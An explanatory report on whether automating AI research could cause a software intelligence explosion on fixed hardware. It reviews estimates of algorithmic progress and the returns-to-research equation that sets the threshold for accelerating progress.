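# Faster AI software progress, compute bottlenecks and the chance of a software intelligence explosion

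## What a software intelligence explosion is and where compute could limit it

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which progress in artificial intelligence (AI) keeps speeding up although the stock of computer hardware stays the same. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more or better research. Nobody has observed such an explosion. The idea has moved from speculation towards economics and measurement because AI companies now hand much of their own work to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures showing that AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

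Much of the disagreement about whether a software intelligence explosion could happen is about compute, the computing power AI companies use to build, test and run their systems.

### Software progress and effective compute

Developers can improve an AI system by training it with more compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. They can also improve its software, which here means both algorithms and training data. One software improvement was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, to Transformers, the type behind today's language models. Filtering poor text out of a training set is another.

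Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Many authors call it algorithmic progress, although better data may account for a large part of it. Anson Ho's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, explains it using a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. For any given training recipe, more compute yields more capability, so the line slopes upward. A better algorithm shifts the line to the left, so developers reach the same capability with less compute. The factor by which the required compute falls is the efficiency gain.

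Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and then finds a method with an efficiency gain of 4. It can match the old model with a quarter of the compute, or spend 10²⁵ FLOP again and get a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the old method. The larger figure is the new model's effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. If the company later adds another method with a gain of 2.5 and triples its physical compute, the accumulated efficiency gain is 10 and effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 30 times the original amount with only 3 times the hardware.

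*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the real example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 times a year. This is a narrow measure, since people want models to do more than predict text.

The graph simplifies by treating an efficiency gain as the same at every size of training run, although some innovations may help more in larger runs. It also fits badly with distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a bigger one. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but as Ho notes, it does not let a company go beyond its best model with the same compute. Some apparent software progress therefore helps companies behind the frontier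 catch up but does little to advance the frontier.

### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the original idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

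In the modern version, the loop starts with an AI system that can do an AI researcher's work of proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. A company runs many copies of it at once. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated that the compute needed to train a leading system could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The copies find better algorithms and prepare better data, which the company uses to build a new system that is more capable, cheaper to run, or both. The company then puts the new system to work on research, and the loop repeats.

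Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion need not follow, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which every AI researcher writes one paper a month, and better software only lets the same hardware run more researchers. The model starts with one researcher, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, hence two months. If the second doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the third then takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling comes sooner than the last. The boundary between slowing and accelerating progress is where each doubling takes exactly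 twice as many papers as the one before. In the usual notation, returns to research (r) equal 1 at that boundary, and progress accelerates when r is higher.

Researchers define an explosion in different ways. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the mathematical case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The dispute over compute concerns self-sustaining acceleration with hardware fixed. This definition does not specify how fast progress is at the start. Progress could start slowly and accelerate, or be very rapid for a year and eventually slow down.

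Holding hardware fixed makes sense, even though companies are buying chips as fast as they can, because software can improve faster than hardware. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), put the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model, and note that adjusting an existing model takes much less. Getting a better chip design into factories and making a new stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. If AI research suddenly sped up, software could go through the loop several times before any extra hardware arrived.

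Even three months would be a serious delay in a fast loop. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could make a training run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for building a stronger system. It is uncertain whether a company could keep doing this with every generation, since any gain used to shorten training can't also be used to increase capability.

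Fixed hardware is thus a test case, since in practice AI companies are adding compute. In November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. AI progress could therefore accelerate even if software improvements alone were not enough to accelerate it. This growth also makes it hard to infer from past data how software would progress on fixed hardware, because nearly all measured software progress took place while compute was rising steeply, and nobody has observed the field working for years with a constant supply.

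### Three uses of compute

Chan and colleagues list limits on compute and data as one of four frictions that could hold back the loop, along with diminishing returns, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time. Compute is used for three different activities, and a shortage would limit each at a different point.

Training compute is the compute used in the run that produces a model. If it stays fixed, research could succeed and still not lead to much better systems. A fixed budget is not a major obstacle if new methods work equally well at any scale, because efficiency gains then raise effective compute without more hardware. But if important methods help more in larger runs, part of past software progress came from increasing the size of runs, and that part would stop when the hardware stopped growing.

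Companies use experiment compute to test ideas before risking them in a main run. Small tests can mislead, and Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. If useful tests have to be large, a fixed set of chips can run only so many each month, and a million additional researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute. Better software lets the same chips run more tests of a given size, so the outcome depends on whether the tests worth running also keep getting larger.

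Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model, whether for customers or for research. It determines how many AI researchers a company can run and how long each can think. The first systems able to do all of AI research might need a lot of compute to run. Eth and Davidson consider a system that needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, so that ten million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people. This limit may weaken as software improves and inference takes less compute.

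Using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and nearly $2 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026) calculated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that only 9.6% of the research and development figure went to the final training runs of released models. They found shares of 22.6% and 12.3% at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation actually performed.

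Looking at only one of these uses can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. Epoch AI judged that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments, than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's research and development spending on compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. But OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, which on its own suggests that better software had replaced compute.

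Models of the explosion also differ in which kinds of compute they include. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) uses "compute" to mean inference compute for automated researchers, and says the model cannot show whether a shortage of training or experiment compute would stop the process. Other models include experiment compute and leave out training compute. A result about one bottleneck does not apply to the others, though all three uses compete for the same chips. A company that runs more AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips has fewer left for their experiments. Outsiders would find it hard to predict how a company would divide its chips, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute goes to research.

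### More copies and smarter systems

A company can strengthen its automated workforce by running more copies of the same AI, or by building an AI that can do things the previous one could not. Tadepalli calls the first an efficiency improvement and the second a capability improvement. The standard growth models add up all research into a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

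In Tadepalli's own model, neither improvement is enough by itself. If AI systems only become cheaper to run, the tasks they still cannot do eventually hold up everything else. If they only become able to do more kinds of task, the same compute has to be spread over more work. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell also warned that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could limit what millions of virtual researchers achieve.

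Toby Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model in which AI becomes more efficient without becoming more intelligent describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. Ord treats such a model as something of a lower limit, since real AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. Tadepalli finds that efficiency alone reaches a limit, but that result starts from a different point. Ord is discussing models in which AI can already do research as well as a person, so no human-only tasks remain to cause a delay, whereas Tadepalli starts earlier, while people still do part of the work.

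Most measurements of software progress concern the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability, whereas the number of copies that can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. The two have often fallen together, and a company can use more efficient training to build a more capable model. But a calculation that uses a figure for one in place of the other needs to justify doing so.

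### Two corrections in opposite directions

Recent estimates of the rate of software progress are higher than those in the early models of the feedback loop, which raises the loop's estimated strength. But much of that progress may have depended on growing compute, which lowers the loop's expected strength when hardware is fixed.

Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI compared these two corrections, which both concern how much software progress a given amount of research effort produces. If the same effort produced faster progress, research looks more productive. If larger training runs produced part of the progress, researchers contributed less of it, and adding millions of automated ones would achieve less than past progress suggests. Ho knew of no existing model that explicitly counted growth in training compute as a source of software progress, and regarded the net effect as unclear. This is partly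 because, if much of the gain came from better training data, automated researchers might be able to keep improving that data without larger training runs.

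## What records of released models show about the speed of software progress

Early models of the feedback loop assumed software progress of about 3 times a year, meaning that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls to a third each year. That figure, like nearly all the higher ones since, comes from records of released models. For each model, researchers need a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a measure of its capability. They calculate software progress as the improvement left over after subtracting the effect of extra compute, so if they misjudge that effect, their estimate of software progress will be wrong too. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the part of economic growth that extra inputs do not explain.

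### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

One method measures software progress by how quickly the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls, such as a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The researcher lists the models that reach this level in order of release and keeps only those that took less training compute than every earlier one. The researcher then plots these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a line, whose slope gives the rate of progress. If the line falls by a factor of 10 each year, software progress is 10 times a year.

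Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a line at each of twelve score levels. The median slope corresponded to progress of 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was almost 60×. Each line was based on only two to eight models, and the results for single levels ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. After also considering other research, Scher settled on 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

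As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B performed better with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is an elevenfold reduction, equivalent to more than 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on the benchmarks in the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, so greater use of inference compute offset some of the reduction in training compute.

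### Fitting a statistical model

The other method uses one equation for how capability depends on compute and time, and fits it to all the models together. The figure of 3 times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted text. Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula for how prediction errors shrink as models and datasets grow:

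L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar date, so that a model of a given size counts as larger the later it appears. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so adding the two growth rates gives the rate at which software increases effective compute.

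By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out post-training, the later phase in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

Text prediction is a narrow measure of capability, and single benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, on which the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. They related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

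C = k log F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with extra compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because the models within each family share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about 6, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

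Small differences in k change this result greatly. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 gives an estimate of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives 20 times a year. A lower k raises the estimate because less of the observed improvement is attributed to compute and more to software, and because each unit of capability is equivalent to more compute.

Other analyses of the same data gave different rates. An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gave 20 times a year, and falling lines like Scher's gave a median of 10. Estimating k from all models together gave only 2.7 to 3.5, which is probably too low. Software improved at the same time as training runs grew, so the slope for compute includes some of the software's effect.

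Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times people on software tasks and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, doubling the training compute lengthened the horizon by roughly 37%. At that rate, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year to produce the observed growth in horizons. Training compute itself grew about fourfold a year, so software progress accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.5. Unlike the 2024 figure, this estimate includes gains from post-training, but the relationship it assumes between compute and horizon comes from just two families of models.

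Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) give a newer estimate in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They related the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three periods, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart. That is a factor of about 3.5 a year. This estimate excludes lasting advantages that individual developers kept to themselves.

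The estimate also depends on which models are included. For the 122 models from ten major developers, the regression coefficients that Mertens and colleagues published imply a total gain of about 2 times over the whole period, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. For the half of those models with the most training compute, the coefficients imply a gain of about 50 times.

### The falling price of running a model

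Prices provide a check on the speed of software progress that doesn't require estimating training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper and companies competed. To remove both effects, they looked only at open-weight models, which tend to sell near cost because anyone can run them, and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about a factor of 3 a year.

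Tadepalli treats the match between this figure and the 2024 training figure as agreement between two kinds of measurement, and pools them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, argues that the match is a coincidence. It says running costs fell mainly because companies distilled ever better large models into small ones. Distillation makes an existing capability cheaper to use, but it does not make the next large model cheaper to train. The objection is reasonable, so the price data add little support to any particular rate for training.

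The table lists the main estimates. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, and others show the spread between model families or capability levels.

| Source | Evidence | Software progress, times a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3 | 1.8–6.3 (95% interval) |
| Scher for MIRI | Falling lines, 2023–2025 | 16 (median); 20 (overall guess) | 2–200 (80% interval for the guess) |
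| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Slopes from three Llama families | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Falling lines | 10 (median) | 2–400 (across capability levels) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 2–37 (95% interval) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | not given |
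| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running models, 2024–2025 | 3 | 1.7–31 (across score levels, before corrections) |

The intervals themselves are uncertain. In the conference version of the 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which is equivalent to efficiency improving by a factor of 1.5 to 64 a year.

### Why the estimates differ

Companies often keep their training compute secret. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of 62 AI systems, found no training compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed model from 2026 in its sample. Only seven systems had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. These gaps help explain why newer estimates of the rate of software progress are scarce. Epoch AI's list of its own work on the subject, which runs to September 2026, has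 no new overall rate after the one Ho gave in February.

Missing compute estimates can also distort the downward trends in training compute. OpenAI's o1 reached the same performance level as xAI's Grok 3 earlier and plausibly with less compute, but it has no reliable compute estimate, so Grok 3 becomes the starting point for that level. Many researchers think that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When a company with better methods then matches such a model using less compute, the saving looks like rapid progress even if that company's methods have not changed. In an extreme case, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute. If that reduction were repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

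Scher repeated the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×, so these two models do not account for the high result.

A deeper problem is that the 2024 equation assigns the same software quality to all models from the same date, even though companies differ in the quality of their software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies decide how far to scale up after seeing how well their methods work. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the benefit of those methods to the data, and software progress looks slower than it is. If good methods instead let a company use less data, software progress looks faster than it is.

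Whitfill estimated the possible size of the error from the scaling law's exponent β, which describes how much extra data helps. β was about 0.37 in experiments that kept the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 when estimated from Ho and colleagues' records. Their method divides by β, so their estimate of the logarithmic growth rate could be about nine times too high. Correcting for an error that large would lower estimated progress from 2.7 times a year to about 1.1 times.

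That would eliminate nearly all the progress that Ho and colleagues measured, but Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and does not know the direction of the bias. The two exponents could also differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues, for example, attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

Mertens and colleagues confirm that the assumption of equal quality is badly wrong. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much performance out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. After allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A line through the models that used the least compute may therefore follow a few unusually efficient or specialised ones. Measuring the effect of compute within model families avoids part of Whitfill's problem, because the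 methods stay the same, but the whole estimate then depends on two or three families.

Distillation makes later models appear to need less compute than they did, because the compute figure usually covers only the small model's own training run, not the large model it was trained to imitate. Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their 2025 estimate. Including them lowered the estimated rate of progress slightly, from 6 to 5 times a year, so distillation does not obviously explain the high figures. The test is weak, though, because companies often do not say whether they used distillation.

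Post-training can bias estimates in either direction. The 2024 study missed all of its benefits, which can be large. The essay cites an efficiency gain of roughly 10 times from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Later studies capture some of the benefits but usually leave out the compute used for post-training, so models with heavy post-training, such as Grok 4, appear to have used less compute than they did. Scher thinks post-training added less than 10% to the compute of most models in the sample.

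Finally, developers may tune models to well-known benchmarks, making scores rise faster than general ability. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks on which major AI companies had reported results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, a small difference that chance could explain. The comparison used only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

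### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Distinguishing two kinds of software progress resolves some of the disagreement. Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress raises the best capability that developers can reach with a given amount of compute.

Researchers can observe catch-up directly, and Scher set out to measure it. To measure frontier progress, they would need to know how much compute 2023 methods would have needed to match the best model of 2025, and nobody has used those methods to train a model that good. Catch-up may be faster because followers can learn from a stronger model's output and know in advance that the goal is achievable. Frontier progress could in principle be faster if old methods gain very little from more compute at large scale.

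The feedback argument depends mainly on frontier progress. AI researchers at the leading company would have no stronger model to learn from and would have to improve on the best existing system with the hardware they had. Catch-up would still help, because the company could run more copies of an existing AI researcher if each copy needed less compute. But fast catch-up alone does not show that the copies could build a better system.

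Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers over the period they studied, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. At the frontier, however, they attribute 80–90% of performance to training compute. In their data, compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 2025, more than enough to explain the whole improvement.

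The comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute. Llama 2 70B was not at the frontier in 2023, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4 that March. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 comes from outside estimates that Mertens and colleagues call very uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models grew about 5 times a year. At that rate, it would have grown about 13 times over the same interval. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models. Compute remained the main driver of frontier performance when Mertens and colleagues removed the most uncertain compute figures, but its exact share is very uncertain.

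Ho and colleagues' 2025 study comes closer to measuring the software progress that matters for an explosion with fixed hardware. In their main model, software alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year at constant training compute, compared with 0.55 units for the frontier overall. They also compared successive models with similar compute budgets directly and found a median gain of 0.4 units a year, with results from 0.1 to 1.6. So roughly half or more of recent progress might have continued without larger training runs.

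But the companies that made those later models had larger models to learn from and growing amounts of compute for experiments. The calculation also assumes that a software improvement helps equally at every scale, which training experiments give reason to doubt.

### Whether early work underestimated progress

In the February 2026 essay, Ho's best guess was that software progress is 10 times a year when all training compute is counted, including post-training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. This is a personal judgement based on the studies above. In one of the essay's examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far better on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, which implies a lower rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

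Insiders, who know their companies' compute figures, offer some support for a rate above 3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4 times a year, compared with a published estimate of 1.68 in 2020. The sceptical essay suggests that such figures may count some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, they may at first run less efficiently together. Engineers who restore the old efficiency might count that as software progress, although the growth in compute already includes it.

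Software efficiency cannot have grown 10 times a year throughout the recent past. At that rate, it would have increased about a million times in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe for algorithms alone and suspects that better data and larger training runs explain much of the measured gain.

Low-end models also point to a slower rate, including the gain of 2.5 times a year in matching GPT-2 at predicting text. Separately, the sceptical essay notes that nanochat, a small open project, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that drop, which leaves a software gain of about 100 times, or slightly less than 2 times a year.

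Software progress may have accelerated recently, which would explain how the long-run average could be low while the current rate is higher. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Reasoning models arrived a few months later. However, their test also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Faster growth in capability could also come from more compute.

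There is a fairly good case that 3 times a year is too low for recent catch-up progress. Scher's lines and most of the 2025 estimates from Ho and colleagues lie above it, and the original figure left out post-training. The 2024 study may still be right about pre-training up to 2023. The case is weaker for the frontier, because several estimates remain close to 3, most of the intervals include it, and nobody has measured what the best developers could have achieved if their compute had not grown. A current rate of 10 times a year is plausible, but the records do not establish it.

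Papers therefore use quite different figures. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes a range from 3 to 60 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the newer estimate of 6 but uses 3 in its calculation, to be conservative. The choice matters less than the raw figures suggest, because models of the feedback loop measure progress in doublings of efficiency. A threefold gain in efficiency is about 1.6 doublings and a tenfold gain is about 3.3, so using 10 instead of 3 roughly doubles the progress attributed to a year of research.

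## How much efficiency each doubling of research buys

A high rate of software progress does not by itself show that the feedback loop would accelerate. Research is very productive if efficiency grows tenfold a year with a constant number of researchers, but much less so if the number of researchers also grows tenfold. Models of the loop therefore compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of research. Most use an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth.

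### The equation

Applied to software, the equation is

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software efficiency accumulated so far. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. R is the amount of research being done at a given time, which analysts have measured by counting researchers, published papers or tests. The constant θ converts units of research into units of efficiency.

The exponent λ describes how well research works in parallel. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.5, it raises the rate only about 1.4 times, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

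The other exponent, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0, a constant research staff can keep producing the same percentage improvement every year. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that Paul Romer's influential 1990 growth model is this case with λ = 1. When β is above 0, research has to keep growing just to hold the growth rate of efficiency steady. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same staff can achieve.

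Suppose that research and efficiency are both growing at constant rates. The right-hand side of the last equation must then be constant too, so the growth of R^λ exactly offsets the decline of A^(−β):

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

The returns to research, r = λ/β, therefore equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research. Under steady growth, cumulative research doubles as often as current research, so efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of current or cumulative research.

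### Why the threshold is 1

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the equation to a world in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, c. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research is proportional to efficiency, R = c · A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Higher efficiency now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It supplies more researchers, which raises the rate through λ, and it leaves harder ideas to find, which lowers the rate through β. If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r > 1, the first effect is stronger and progress accelerates. The amount of compute affects how fast progress is at the start but not whether it speeds up or slows down.

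Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The time needed for the next doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(β−λ) = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

The toy model of AI researchers writing papers follows this formula with λ = 1. In its slowing case r is 0.63, and in its accelerating case r is 1.71.

λ has no separate effect on the threshold, but it strongly affects the pace. Eth and Davidson modeled cases where the first doubling after full automation takes a month, leaving out the stepping-on-toes effect. At an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. At an r of 3, each takes 37% less time, so the second takes 19 days and the third 12. With λ set to 0.5, each doubling would take 16% longer than the last at the lower r and 21% less time at the higher one.

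Even with r below 1, progress can be fast for a while. In the case where r is 0.7, the first five doublings take about 300 days and raise efficiency roughly 30-fold.

### From 3 times a year to 10

The steady-growth formula gives a quick estimate of r by dividing the annual growth of efficiency by the annual growth of research, both in natural logarithms. Efficiency growth of 3 times a year is ln 3, or 1.10, and growth of 10 times a year is ln 10, or 2.30.

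Tadepalli estimates that research multiplies by about 2.4 each year, a growth rate of 0.86 in natural logs. The estimate comes from staff counts since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which grew at a rate of 0.85 a year at OpenAI and about 0.88 across AI companies. With the old rate of software progress, r is 1.10/0.86, or 1.28. With Ho's newer best guess of 10 times a year, it is 2.30/0.86, or 2.68.

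With λ at 0.5, the old rate would make each doubling of efficiency take about 7% less time than the one before, and the new rate would make it take about 20% less. An r of 0.8 would instead make each doubling take about 9% longer. If the first doubling took a month, efficiency in the equation would become infinite after about 14 months at the old rate and about 5 months at the new one. Real software would reach physical limits first, but the new rate would leave much less time to notice the acceleration and respond.

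By this calculation, the faster rate only roughly doubles estimates of r, whereas Ho wrote in the 2026 essay for Epoch AI that it should raise them "several-fold". The table shows r for other combinations, using Tadepalli's range for the growth of research.

| Software progress, times a year | r if research grows 1.9 times a year | r if research grows 2.4 times a year | r if research grows 3.2 times a year |
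|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

By this method, r is above 1 whenever efficiency grows faster than research. In the middle column, that means software efficiency has to grow by more than about 2.4 times a year. The old figure of 3 times a year was only slightly above that, so counting research a little differently could put r on either side of 1. A rate of 10 times a year would leave a much wider margin, but the lower end of Ho's range, 2 times a year, still gives an r of 0.8.

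### Estimates from chess, vision and language

Researchers had estimated r for several kinds of software before this correction. The best data come from chess. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program whose developers publish how much stronger each new version is. Playing strength also rises with computing time, so gains from better software can be converted into equivalent increases in computing time. Erdil and colleagues treated 100 points of Elo, the standard chess rating, as equivalent to about a doubling of computing time. They measured research by the number of tests of proposed changes that the project completed each day.

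These records provided 255 measurements of efficiency, enough to estimate the two exponents separately. The estimates were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, so r was 0.83. The standard error of r was 0.15, so the data do not exclude an r slightly above 1. The statistical model allowed for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

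The chess data can also be used to test a shortcut for estimating r, which is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23% a year, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full model. The shortcut works when research and efficiency have both been growing steadily for a long time, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. If a project's staff never grows, for example, its efficiency still improves every year, so dividing by the growth of research gives an infinite r, however fast ideas are getting harder to find.

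The AI figures of 1.28 and 2.68 come from the same shortcut. An error as large as the one for chess would reduce them to about 0.4 and 0.9, both below the threshold. There is no reason to expect an error of exactly that size, or even in that direction, but one that large would cancel the whole correction.

For other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They started with a very broad range for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and used Bayesian statistics to update it with that single rate. They measured research by the number of authors publishing on each subject. The resulting median r was above 1 in all four fields, at 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solvers, which look for ways to satisfy logical formulas.

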